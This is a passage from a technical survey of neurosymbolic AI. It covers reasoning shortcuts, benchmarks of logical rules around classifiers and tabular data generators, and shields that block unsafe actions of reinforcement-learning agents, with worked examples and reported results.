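Here g is the true combination of concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and α(g) is the combination the network outputs for it. The function β applies the rules to get the final answer. S contains the combinations that occur in the training data, and A contains every map α the network could learn. The bracket equals 1 if α(g) leads to the right answer for every g in S, and 0 otherwise.

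The formula assumes that each image determines which concepts are present, that each combination of concepts leads to one answer, and that the rules are correct. It covers deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always outputs the same concepts for the same true combination.

In the driving case there are four combinations: an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, or a red light and a pedestrian together. To obey the rule, the network must label the empty road correctly, because only that label leads to "go". It can swap or merge the labels of the other three, since they all lead to "stop". That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from combinations to labels, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the network also labels green lights, which the rule doesn't mention, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 2² × 6⁶ − 1 = 186,623.

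Four things in the formula determine the count, and each is a possible cause of shortcuts.

The rules determine how many combinations share an answer. If the car had to respond differently to each of the four scenes, each answer would identify one combination and there would be no shortcuts. An engineer can sometimes add a rule that separates two concepts. For example, if red and green lights can never be on together, the network cannot report a pedestrian as a red light in a scene where it also detects a green one. This helps only if the training data contains such scenes. Engineers can't add rules this way in arithmetic because the rules of addition are fixed.

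Training does not constrain what the network reports for combinations missing from the data. If a red light and a pedestrian never occur together in training, the number of shortcuts in the driving case rises from 26 to 35. In some of the added maps, the network reports an empty road when both are present. Adding the right examples can remove shortcuts. Suppose a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and reads each image separately. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5 and therefore of 4, and adding 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3 and therefore 2. Complete data does not always remove every shortcut, and the driving case still has 26 when all four combinations occur in training.

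The loss determines which maps count as a perfect fit. If it depends only on final answers, every map in the count fits perfectly, but an extra term can penalise some of them, such as those that give different digits the same name.

The family of networks determines which maps are possible. For example, a network that receives the whole image can output "red light" in response to a pedestrian, which is impossible for a detector that receives only the traffic light.

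### What the count implies for training

A network can also mix deterministic shortcuts. If it reports a pedestrian as a red light 30% of the time, the answer is still always "stop". A count of zero deterministic shortcuts therefore does not automatically rule out every shortcut. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues restate a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues that solves this problem for many systems. If the count is zero and the symbolic layer has a property called extremality, any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts. Extremality means that when two combinations of concepts lead to different answers, a mixture of them always leaves the layer less confident than the better of the two would. Layers that calculate with exact probabilities, including semantic loss and semantic probabilistic layers, have this property.

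A theorem by Yang and colleagues, restated in the overview, shows that when several combinations of concepts share an answer, some network has zero loss on the final answers but infinite loss on the concepts, because it gives the true combination a probability of zero. The theorem assumes that the network can learn any map, and it does not imply that training will find this one. However, trained networks do learn shortcuts in benchmark tests.

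### How hard it is to check a specification

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative reading shows that a shortcut exists, and a computer can check it quickly. Showing that there are no shortcuts requires excluding every alternative, and no known method gives a short proof of this for every rule set. The proof of coNP-completeness turns any logical formula into a rule set whose shortcuts match the formula's solutions one for one, so the rule set is free of shortcuts exactly when the formula has no solution.

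Counting shortcuts is #P-complete by the same construction, so it is as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Finding the smallest repair, meaning the fewest facts an engineer can add to leave only the intended reading, is NP-hard. The engineer chooses these facts from a list of candidates, each of which fixes the meaning of one or more outputs. The NP-hardness proof allows several outputs to share a meaning.

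These results describe the worst case, so checks on particular rule sets may still be fast. Takemura and colleagues ran a logic solver on rule sets from eight benchmark tasks, some of them simplified, and each search took about half a second or less. The solver stopped at 10,000 alternatives, which was enough to show that a task had shortcuts but not to count them all.

They also give a simple repair method that doesn't look for the smallest repair. It repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes one output on which that shortcut is wrong. With k shortcuts, it needs at most k rounds. In the four-digit example, it fixes n1 as 1 and then n0 as 0, which removes all seven shortcuts in two rounds.

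### The dispute over independent probabilities

Many systems give each concept its own probability and multiply these together, as in the two-lamp example. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that treating the concepts as independent forces the network into certainty and makes training harder. For two digits that sum to 3, the semantic loss has four separate minima, at (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the network has to pass through higher loss to move from one to another. If the network could assign any probability to any pair, the minima would form a single connected region.

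Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame missing examples instead. The full semantic loss, they point out, has one part for images that obey the rule and another for images that break it:

- obeys: −log p(rule holds)
- breaks: −log(1 − p(rule holds))

Van Krieken and colleagues analysed only the part for images that obey the rule. To test the effect of adding images that break it, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires built traffic lights from handwritten digits, with 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one. They gave each lamp its own network and trained on 3,200 pairs of images, labelled only by whether the pair obeyed the rule against two lit lamps. The networks learned to recognise both lamps almost perfectly without labels for individual lamps. When trained without the rule-breaking pairs, they classified both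 lamps as off for every image. A single network that took both images and chose among the four combinations, without assuming independence, tended to give the same answer for all three legal scenes even when trained with the rule-breaking pairs.

The counting formula explains these results. With a separate detector for each lamp and all four scenes in the data, only the correct map fits. Without the rule-breaking scene, eight maps fit, including one that maps every lamp to off. For the single network, 27 maps fit even with all four scenes. The separate networks differ from the single one in two ways. Their probabilities are independent, and each network receives only its own lamp as input. The second difference is enough to explain why the separate networks had no shortcuts.

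The experiment shows that rule-breaking examples can give the symbols their intended meaning. But if the rule states a fact about the world, such as that red and green are never on together, ordinary photographs contain no such examples. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that engineers then usually add semantic loss to an ordinary loss on labelled examples. This can supply the missing information, but only if the labels cover the concepts.

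Their digits were also clear, so the networks never had to represent uncertainty. A follow-up by van Krieken and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), examines uncertainty directly. In an example that Marconato and colleagues take from it, a network sees two images, each a 0 or a 1, and is trained only on whether they differ. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 gives the same answers. For a 1 followed by a 0, a network that allowed for both readings would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. If it treats the digits as independent, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all four pairs get 0.25. Half the probability then falls on pairs that do not differ, so the network cannot allow for both readings and still give the right answer a probability of 1. The objection about missing examples does not apply here, because the training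 data contains both kinds of answer.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also argue that independence is not a limitation in a sufficiently powerful logic programming language. A program can create a dependence from independent parts by adding a hidden variable, such as a coin toss that decides between (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is correct, but the engineer has to add that variable, because a network that outputs only one probability per concept doesn't have it.

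### What the remedies guarantee and what they cost

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved how several remedies change the set of maps that the formula counts. For the driving case, with all four combinations in the data, the results are:

| Remedy | Shortcuts left | Labels needed besides "stop" and "go" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | None |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | 5 | None |
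| Train on the emergency rule as well | 3 | The right action in an emergency for each combination |
| Label pedestrians | 3 | One concept for each combination |
| Label pedestrians and red lights | 0 | Both concepts for each combination |
| Use a separate detector for each concept | 0 | None, but someone must locate the light and the road |

Reconstruction needs no concept labels. The network must rebuild the image from its concepts and some information about style, so it cannot give two different scenes the same description. But it can still swap the names of red lights and pedestrians throughout. The proof assumes that the network keeps concepts and style separate, and according to the overview, reconstruction is impractical for real street scenes.

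Training on several tasks keeps only the maps that work for all of them. With the emergency rule, the three remaining shortcuts always report pedestrians correctly and can be wrong about a red light only when a pedestrian is also present. They would not endanger anyone under either rule, so a shortcut count above zero isn't always a reason to reject a system.

A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets both 4 + 5 = 9 and 4 × 5 = 20 right. The overview is therefore mistaken when it states that requiring the products 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 = 6, as well as the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, leaves only the intended reading. Including a sum such as 5 + 5 = 10 would expose the swap.

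Concept labels give the most direct guarantee, but a very large number of them may be needed. A flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of concept values and still be wrong about the others, so in the worst case every combination needs at least one labelled example. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, as in one driving benchmark, there are 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million.

Prototypes can reduce the amount of labelling needed. The engineer labels a few examples of each concept, and the network assigns each new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. According to the overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that even one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of possible meanings as much as full labelling does. The proof assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters inside the network, which may not be true of concepts without a distinct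 appearance.

Separate detectors can remove shortcuts without concept labels, and a result by Wang and colleagues in the overview extends this to finite amounts of data. It applies when one network reads each of k objects separately and k copies of one value always give a different answer from k copies of another. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums, but checking whether two digits differ does not, because both pairs give "no". When the condition holds, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error as the answer error approaches zero. For two digits, an answer error of 1% therefore allows a concept error of the order of 10%. The number of training examples that guarantees a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k, which becomes very large for long lists. In street scenes, someone also has to separate the objects first,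 and the boxes that mark them are seldom available.

Other remedies have weaker support. Marconato and colleagues report no proof that two of them reduce the number of shortcuts: spreading probability evenly over the concepts, and teaching the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts. Smoothing, which stops the network from becoming too certain, has a proven effect on the expected concept error but leaves mixed shortcuts in place.

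An engineer can try to find out which concepts any remaining shortcuts affect. One method trains several networks and encourages them to learn different groundings. If one network calls pedestrians red lights and another calls red lights pedestrians, their average is uncertain about both concepts but still confident about green lights. This uncertainty shows where a few concept labels would help most, though it doesn't correct the grounding. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

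## Benchmark tests of rules around classifiers and data generators

Researchers have measured how often ordinary networks break sensible rules, and whether enforcing the rules makes their answers more accurate. They tested this on road videos, generated tables, and artificial tasks whose rules they can tighten or loosen.

### Road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical rules to 22 existing videos of street scenes, each about eight minutes long. A detector has to draw a box around each road user or traffic light and choose its labels from a set of 41, which name agents ("cyclist"), actions ("turn left") and locations ("pavement"). Of these rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Another 27 allow a label only alongside at least one label from a given set. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian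 or a cyclist. The remaining two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together the rules allow about five million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

Six detectors, all among the best of their time, learned the task without the rules. More than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule, at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Many of these violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictions. A box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location, and most predictions broke roughly two. However, every detector sometimes labelled a light both red and green.

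Giunchiglia and colleagues then added the rules to each detector in nine ways: three training penalties, three methods of repair, and three combinations of the two. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector gives more confidence to correct labels than to incorrect ones. The penalties alone changed the score by −1.2 to +1.4 points and did not significantly reduce rule violations.

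Repair removed every violation, but its effect on the score depended on which labels it changed. Changing as few labels as possible lowered the score of all six detectors by 0.2 to 0.4 points. When two labels contradict each other, deleting either is a single change, so this method does not favor the correct one. A second method put a higher penalty on changing labels that the detector usually gets right. It never lowered the score, but any gain was less than 0.2 points.

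The best system combined a penalty with the weighted repair and scored 31.8, compared with 30.8 for the same detector without rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues conclude that rules can always improve a detector. This conclusion rests on a lenient test, which takes the best of nine methods for each detector, each at its best setting.

### Generated tables

Organisations sometimes use synthetic tables when real records are scarce or private. A generator learns from the real table and produces new rows, but a plausible-looking row can be impossible, such as a patient whose maximum haemoglobin level is below the minimum. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested five neural generators on six datasets, each with 4 to 31 rules. The share of rows that broke a rule ranged from 3% to 100% and exceeded 50% in 16 of the 30 generator-dataset pairs. Adding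 a layer that moves each value into its permitted range reduced every rate to zero, as its proof guarantees.

Stoian and colleagues measured how useful the synthetic rows were by training classifiers on them and testing those classifiers on real rows. They report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. When the layer was part of the generator during training, the average score rose by 0.010 to 0.065 for four generators and fell by 0.001 for the fifth. When they added the layer to generators that were already trained, the score fell slightly for four of the five.

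The benefit therefore came from training with the layer, whereas CASPER's gains in path-finding came from enforcing the rules when the model was used. The tasks probably account for the difference, since a path with one gap is useless but a row with one impossible value can still help train a classifier.

The layer improved realism much less. Stoian and colleagues trained other classifiers to tell synthetic rows from real ones. These classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.95 without the layer and 0.87 to 0.93 with it, even though the rows produced with the layer broke no rules.

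*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the layer to rules that contain "if" and "or". In a table of house prices, for example, a house in either of two postcodes must cost more than $400,000. Across five generators and four classification datasets, the new layer raised the F1 score in 19 of 20 cases. Stoian and Giunchiglia also tried discarding rows that broke a rule and drawing new ones, which lowered the score in 17 of 20 cases. For one generator, discarding reduced the score from 0.717 to 0.420, while the layer raised it to 0.731. Discarding can distort the table because it keeps only the kinds of row that the generator gets right. For the house prices, every row from all five generators broke a rule, so discarding would have left no rows.

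Some newer generators learn simple rules almost perfectly from the data. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) uses a census table that records education twice, as a qualification and as the matching number of years. In 32,561 generated rows, the generator REaLTabFormer mismatched the two about 3 times and TabDiff about 62, but TabTreeFormer mismatched them in 61% of rows. A program with the rule written into it made no mismatches.

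Equations are harder to learn because a generated number has to match the result of a calculation. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, tested four generators, including a diffusion model, a recent type, on seven datasets. Five of the datasets had equations such as "subtotal equals unit price times quantity", and between 98% and 100% of the generated rows broke at least one. Zhao and colleagues repaired the finished tables until no row broke any of the rules they were enforcing. Usefulness rose on four datasets, in one case from 0.486 to 0.976, and fell by at most 0.042 on the other three.

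The order of repairs also mattered. On a table of basketball statistics, correcting the inequalities before the equations left some inequalities broken in 24 of 36 runs, because the second step undid part of the first. Correcting the equations first, then leaving their columns unchanged while correcting the inequalities, avoided this.

### Rules on the input side

The table experiments also test the use of rules to screen training data, since the classifiers were trained on the synthetic rows. Discarding rows that broke the rules usually made the classifiers worse, while building the rules into the generator usually made them better. The experiments do not test checks on live inputs, such as rejecting a camera frame that is too dark.

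A network can also receive rules as information. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which creates a row by removing noise in many small steps. A language model proposes rules from the column names and documentation, and the system checks them against the real training data. The generator then receives the encoded rules and can use them at every step. During training, the system randomly hides some rules so that the generator learns to work without them.

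This method does not force rows to obey the rules. Wang and colleagues report that it improves realism, consistency with the rules and usefulness over earlier generators. On one dataset, it scored 97.1% for reproducing relationships in the data, compared with 96.3% for TabDiff. The two generators also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

### NeSySy: tasks with adjustable rules

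In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Mykhailo Buleshnyi, Zsolt Zombori and Michael Benedikt object that ROAD-R's rules are very simple, since most only forbid pairs of labels. A fixed set of rules also can't be used to test how methods perform as the rules become harder. Their program, NeSySy, generates both the rules and the data.

In the main experiments, a network receives ten numbers and must predict 15 yes-or-no outputs. Each rule involves three of the outputs and forbids one of their eight possible combinations, such as "A on, B off, C on". Two rules per output, 30 in total, allow several hundred of the 32,768 possible answers, while four per output allow only a few dozen.

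To give each input a correct answer, NeSySy then trains a separate network to produce varied answers that stay close to the rules. If one of these answers breaks a rule, a solver replaces it with the legal answer that changes the fewest outputs, so every final answer obeys the rules. NeSySy can also discard illegal examples and draw new ones, but this makes the tasks easier. In one comparison, an ordinary network answered 91% of cases correctly when NeSySy discarded illegal examples and 71% when it repaired them. The experiments below use repaired examples.

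Buleshnyi and colleagues compared four methods:

- The plain network gives each output its own probability and never receives the rules.
- Solver repair uses the same kind of network, but replaces each illegal answer with the nearest legal one.
- CCN+ includes its correction layer in the network during both training and use.
- The sequential model adds a second network, which chooses the outputs one at a time. It takes account of the plain network's probabilities and its own earlier choices, but it never receives the rules.

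An answer counts as correct only if all 15 outputs are right. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the plain network, in percentage points. Solver repair and CCN+ have no violations by design.

| Rules per output | Solver repair | CCN+ | Sequential model | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
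| 3 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | +1.6 | −1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Solver repair cannot lower accuracy here, because it changes only illegal answers, which are always wrong. It cannot fix wrong answers that obey the rules, so it can raise accuracy by at most the plain network's violation rate. With two rules per output, it raised accuracy by 3.9 of a possible 10.5 points, correcting a little over a third of the illegal answers.

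This explains why the same kind of minimal repair helped here but lowered the scores on ROAD-R. The ROAD-R score counts correct labels individually, so deleting one lowers it. In NeSySy, an answer with one wrong output already counts as completely wrong, so a bad repair cannot make it worse.

The changes for CCN+ are about as large as their standard errors (0.8 to 1.3 points), so they may be due to chance. CCN+ leaves legal answers unchanged, so if the loss at four rules per output is real, it must come from the layer's effect on training.

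Buleshnyi and colleagues also tested real-number outputs, using the layer that Stoian and Giunchiglia built for tables. With two rules per output, the layer increased the average error by 38% relative to the plain network. With three or more, its preparation step timed out. Solver repair reduced the error by 3% to 5%.

Exact repair did better than both trainable layers, but NeSySy's design may favour it. NeSySy created many of its correct answers with the same repair operation, and the layers processed the outputs in an order that ignored how well the network predicts each one. Stoian and colleagues instead choose the order so that the layer makes the smallest changes to the columns the generator has learned best.

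The sequential model has an advantage because it can represent dependencies, which the plain network's independent probabilities cannot. For example, it can choose A and then leave B off. It can learn such patterns because every example obeys the rules.

The small number of different answers probably helped too. A sample of 3,000 examples contained about 75 different answers with two rules per output and about 15 with four. If there were millions of legal combinations, as in ROAD-R, learning them from examples would be much harder.

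### When explicit rules are worth having

A common argument for rules is that they make up for a lack of data. NeSySy partly supports it. With two rules per output, Buleshnyi and colleagues varied the number of training examples and again measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Training examples | Solver repair | CCN+ | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.3 | +0.8 | +8.4 |
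| 400 | +6.1 | 0.0 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | +2.9 | −0.6 | +6.1 |
| 16,000 | +1.7 | −1.3 | +3.9 |

Solver repair helped most with few examples. But the sequential model did at least as well with 80 examples, although that result has a standard error of 3.4 points. A gain over a plain network therefore does not show that the rules were necessary, since a better model may achieve the same gain without them. Buleshnyi and colleagues recommend including a sequential model in such comparisons.

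Rules can also help more when the network is small. In another experiment, the training labels showed only whether each hidden set of outputs obeyed a rule. One learner predicted the outputs and used the rule to calculate the label, while the other predicted the label directly. The learner that used the rule did better when the networks were small and the rules were of medium tightness. The difference almost disappeared as the networks became deeper.

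Explicit rules are easier to justify when violations are unacceptable. With two rules per output, the sequential model broke a rule about once in 90 answers. With four, its measured violation rate was 0.0%, but that does not guarantee it will never break a rule. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest repairing its answers with a solver, which would guarantee that they follow the rules and, if the rules are right, could not make a correct answer wrong.

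Explicit rules should also be easier to change, because a solver can apply a new rule immediately, while a sequential model would need new examples and more training. The experiments did not test this, and they compared the four methods only on rules that are the same for every input. When NeSySy applied different rules to different ranges of inputs, the plain network became less accurate and broke more rules, so enforcement might be more useful for such rules.

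Training time depends heavily on the software. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, used several systems to answer the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" about simple images. Training took 755 milliseconds per example with DeepProbLog and 13 milliseconds with Scallop. Scallop can save time by keeping only the most probable lines of reasoning.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about interpretability. The NeSySy paper mentions interpretability as an established benefit of symbolic knowledge, but its experiments measure only accuracy, error and violations. The experiments on ROAD-R and the table studies by Stoian and her colleagues also measure performance and compliance, not whether anyone understands the system better. Zhao and colleagues attach a plain-language description to each rule for people to inspect, but test only the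 executable version.

### Wrong and incomplete rules

The gains above come from rules that fit the data. NeSySy constructs its data to obey the rules, and Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every labelled box in ROAD-R. They dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some human labels broke it. When labels are wrong in this way, enforcing a correct rule can lower the measured score even when it corrects the detector's output.

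If a hard constraint is false in 5% of cases, it makes every answer in those cases wrong. If the network alone would have answered three quarters of them correctly, enforcing the constraint lowers accuracy by 3.75 points, almost as much as solver repair raised it in its best result in the first NeSySy table. A false soft constraint does less harm because labelled examples can outweigh it in training.

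Rules are more likely to be wrong when a language model writes them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Rules about categories that the models proposed in a single attempt caught 44% of the violations in a test set. When a program checked each proposal against the full table and returned counterexamples for revision, the share rose to 97% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 96% with Claude Sonnet 5. The test measured the quality of the rules, not how much bad rules would harm a generated table.

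The checks also have limits. Zhao and colleagues accept a rule that fails on up to 0.5% of the real rows it applies to, so enforcing it could change up to one in 200 rows that were already realistic. Even a rule that fits every real row may do so by coincidence.

Stoian and Giunchiglia compared their full layer with an older one that enforced only the simple inequalities and ignored rules with "if" or "or". With the older layer, many rows still broke the ignored rules, and in one case every row did. The effect on usefulness was smaller. The full set of rules gave a better F1 score in 13 of 20 cases, but two other measures showed no significant difference.

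## Tests of filters on the actions of learned agents

Each action an agent takes changes the situation in which it must act next, whereas an impossible row in a generated table does not affect the next row. A car heading for a cliff may already be going too fast to stop while it is still on the road and breaking no rule. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, therefore has to check whether an action would make a later violation unavoidable.

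Researchers have mostly tested shields on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. An action might be a turn of a steering wheel or, for an agent built on a language model, a call to a software tool.

### How a shield finds the safe actions

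In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a temporal rule, such as "the tank never overflows", and a simplified model of the environment, which lists every state that each action could lead to. A program starts with all the states that obey the rule and repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set, until no such state remains. In the remaining states, known as the winning region, the agent can stay safe indefinitely. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in that region.

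Suppose a tank must hold between 1 and 10 litres. In each step it gains 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and loses 0 or 1 if the valve is closed.

| Level | Open valve leads to | Closed valve leads to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | open |
| 2 to 8 | 10 at most | 1 at least | both |
| 9 | 10 or 11 | 8 or 9 | closed |
| 10 | 11 or 12 | 9 or 10 | closed |

Every level from 1 to 10 litres has a safe action, so the program removes nothing. If we add a rule, adapted from the paper's tank example, that an opened valve must stay open for at least three steps, the program does remove some states. A level of 9 litres with one compulsory open step to come is within the limits, but that step could raise it to 11, so the program removes that state. It then removes 7 litres with two open steps to come, because that state could lead to the first, and so the agent can't open the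 valve at 5 litres. The agent can now open a closed valve only at 4 litres or below, because three open steps can add 6 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in the model. Many blocked actions would still have turned out well. For example, the shield always blocks opening at 9 litres, even though the tank might have gained only 1 litre.

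"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" tested shields, which are filters that block actions that would break a rule, on a robot in a grid, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and a water tank. The shielded agents never broke the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster, though in Seaquest the shield made no difference to the score. The paper does not report how often the shields intervened.

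### When the sensor or the model is wrong

If the tank's sensor reads 8 when the level is 9, the shield allows the agent to open the valve, and the level can reach 11. A sensor that always reads 1 litre low would then show 10, as the model predicts, so the overflow would not appear in the shield's records.

The guarantee also fails if the model is wrong, for example if an open valve can add 3 litres, because the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that match the model. Their method counts any state that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, so after a contradiction the shield allows every action. An engineer who wanted more caution could treat the contradiction as an alarm instead.

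*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) covers agents that cannot observe their exact state. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given its observations so far, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by 1 litre either way, a reading of 8 means the true level is 7, 8 or 9. The shield then allows opening only at readings of 7 or below and closing only at readings of 3 or above. With an error of up to 4 litres, a reading of 5 could mean any level from 1 to 9, and the shield would block both actions unless earlier readings had narrowed the range.

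This shield requires a model of every result that can occur, but it does not require their probabilities. Carr and colleagues tested it on six grid tasks with 5,000 training episodes each. On average, the unshielded agent broke the safety rule 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while the shielded agent never broke it.

The shield's effect on reward varied by task. In a maze of traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, the shield often allowed every action and barely improved what the agent learned.

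People are hard to model. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) used simulated drivers to choose the settings for a robot car's shield, then tested it with 18 real people. According to the paper, ensuring safety in practice would require more conservative settings, tuned to data from real drivers.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that shields have seen little use, partly because building the model a shield needs takes considerable effort and expertise. Their software builds this model automatically for some grid worlds, but can handle only small numbers of states. An agent can also learn the model as it acts. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the agent may need data about actions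 that the shield would block.

### Shields that use probabilities

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a probability that each action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b)

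In this formula, s is the state, a is an action, π is the original policy and π⁺ is the shielded policy. The sum runs over all actions b. The formula has the same form as the one for the semantic probabilistic layer, except that an action can be partly safe.

In the paper's driving example, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the only alternative is braking, which is always safe, and the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22. But if the policy gave accelerating a probability of 0.95, the shielded car would still accelerate 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original according to the shield's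 own model. This guarantee is much weaker than that of a hard constraint.

They add a training penalty for unsafe policies by applying the semantic loss to the probability of acting safely. They tested the combination on a car-racing game and two games about collecting stars, using sensors that were either perfect or more than 99% accurate. The table shows the average differences from an agent with no shield and from one whose shield blocks actions outright. Violations include those during training.

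| Sensors | Violations, against no shield | Reward, against no shield | Violations, against blocking | Reward, against blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −50.2% | +0.5% | −25.7% | +4.8% |
| Noisy | −51.3% | +4.5% | −24.5% | +6.5% |

This shield adjusts probabilities and does not block individual actions, so there are no separate interventions to count.

In car racing, the blocking shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even when its sensor readings were all correct. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum, which the shield also needed.

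Looking further ahead improves the shield's results, but computation time grows quickly. In one of the star games, extending the shield's lookahead from one step to three reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the reward from 0.81 to 0.86. One evaluation of the shield's circuit took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

Pranger and Könighofer also calculate probabilities, but use them to block any action whose risk of eventually leading to a violation exceeds a chosen threshold. The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If every action exceeds the threshold, their shield allows the least risky. In a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, agents shielded with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% committed only a few violations and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable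 reward but kept falling into the lava. Because the threshold applies to each action separately, risk can accumulate over a journey. An agent that took 100 actions, each with an independent 1% risk, would have a 63% chance of at least one violation.

### Shields written as short programs

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, produce shields that fit in a few lines of code. Their shield for a small drone first calculates a backup command from the drone's angle η and its rate of turn ω:

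κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. Otherwise it lets the command through. An older method, VRL, makes the same decision with a fourth-degree polynomial.

Shi and colleagues tested both methods on eight simulated control systems, including drones, self-driving cars and balancing poles. They ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Without a shield, 7.9% of runs broke a safety rule, and with either shield none did. The new shields intervened 313 times per system on average, or about once in 16,000 steps, compared with 473 times for VRL. Interventions ranged from 17 for a line of four cars to 1,133 for one of the balancing poles. The main comparisons cover safety, computing overhead and interventions, but not reward.

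Shi and colleagues formally verify the backup formula, but they choose the threshold, 0.59 in this case, by running simulations and counting violations and unnecessary interventions, so the absence of violations is partly a test result. With no violations in 1,000 runs of a system, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3% of runs, at the 95% confidence level.

### Shielding in training or only in use

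An engineer can train an agent with the shield or add the shield after training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in five control tasks and found that agents trained with the shield performed better. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Its average score, where lower is better, was 6,912 when it trained with the shield and 11,371 when it trained without it and got the shield afterwards. The shield added after training intervened 13.5 times on average, often enough to disrupt the strategy the car had learned.

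When several safe replacements were available, choosing them to minimise interventions reduced the average number of interventions to 11.4 but raised the cost to 11,791. Choosing them to minimise cost gave a cost of 10,768, with 17.4 interventions. A low intervention rate therefore does not reliably indicate good performance. Brorholt and colleagues also tried penalising unsafe behaviour in training without a shield, which reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

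Training with a shield can leave the policy dependent on it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes experiments with a two-player version of Snake, in which a snake loses if it crashes into its opponent. Some agents trained with an ordinary shield, and others with a shield that also penalised them for each action it blocked. The strict penalising shield blocked actions with more than a 1% risk of a crash, and the lenient one blocked those with more than a 50% risk. Each policy then played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

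| Training | Wins, no shield in use | Wins, shield in use | Reward, no shield in use | Reward, shield in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
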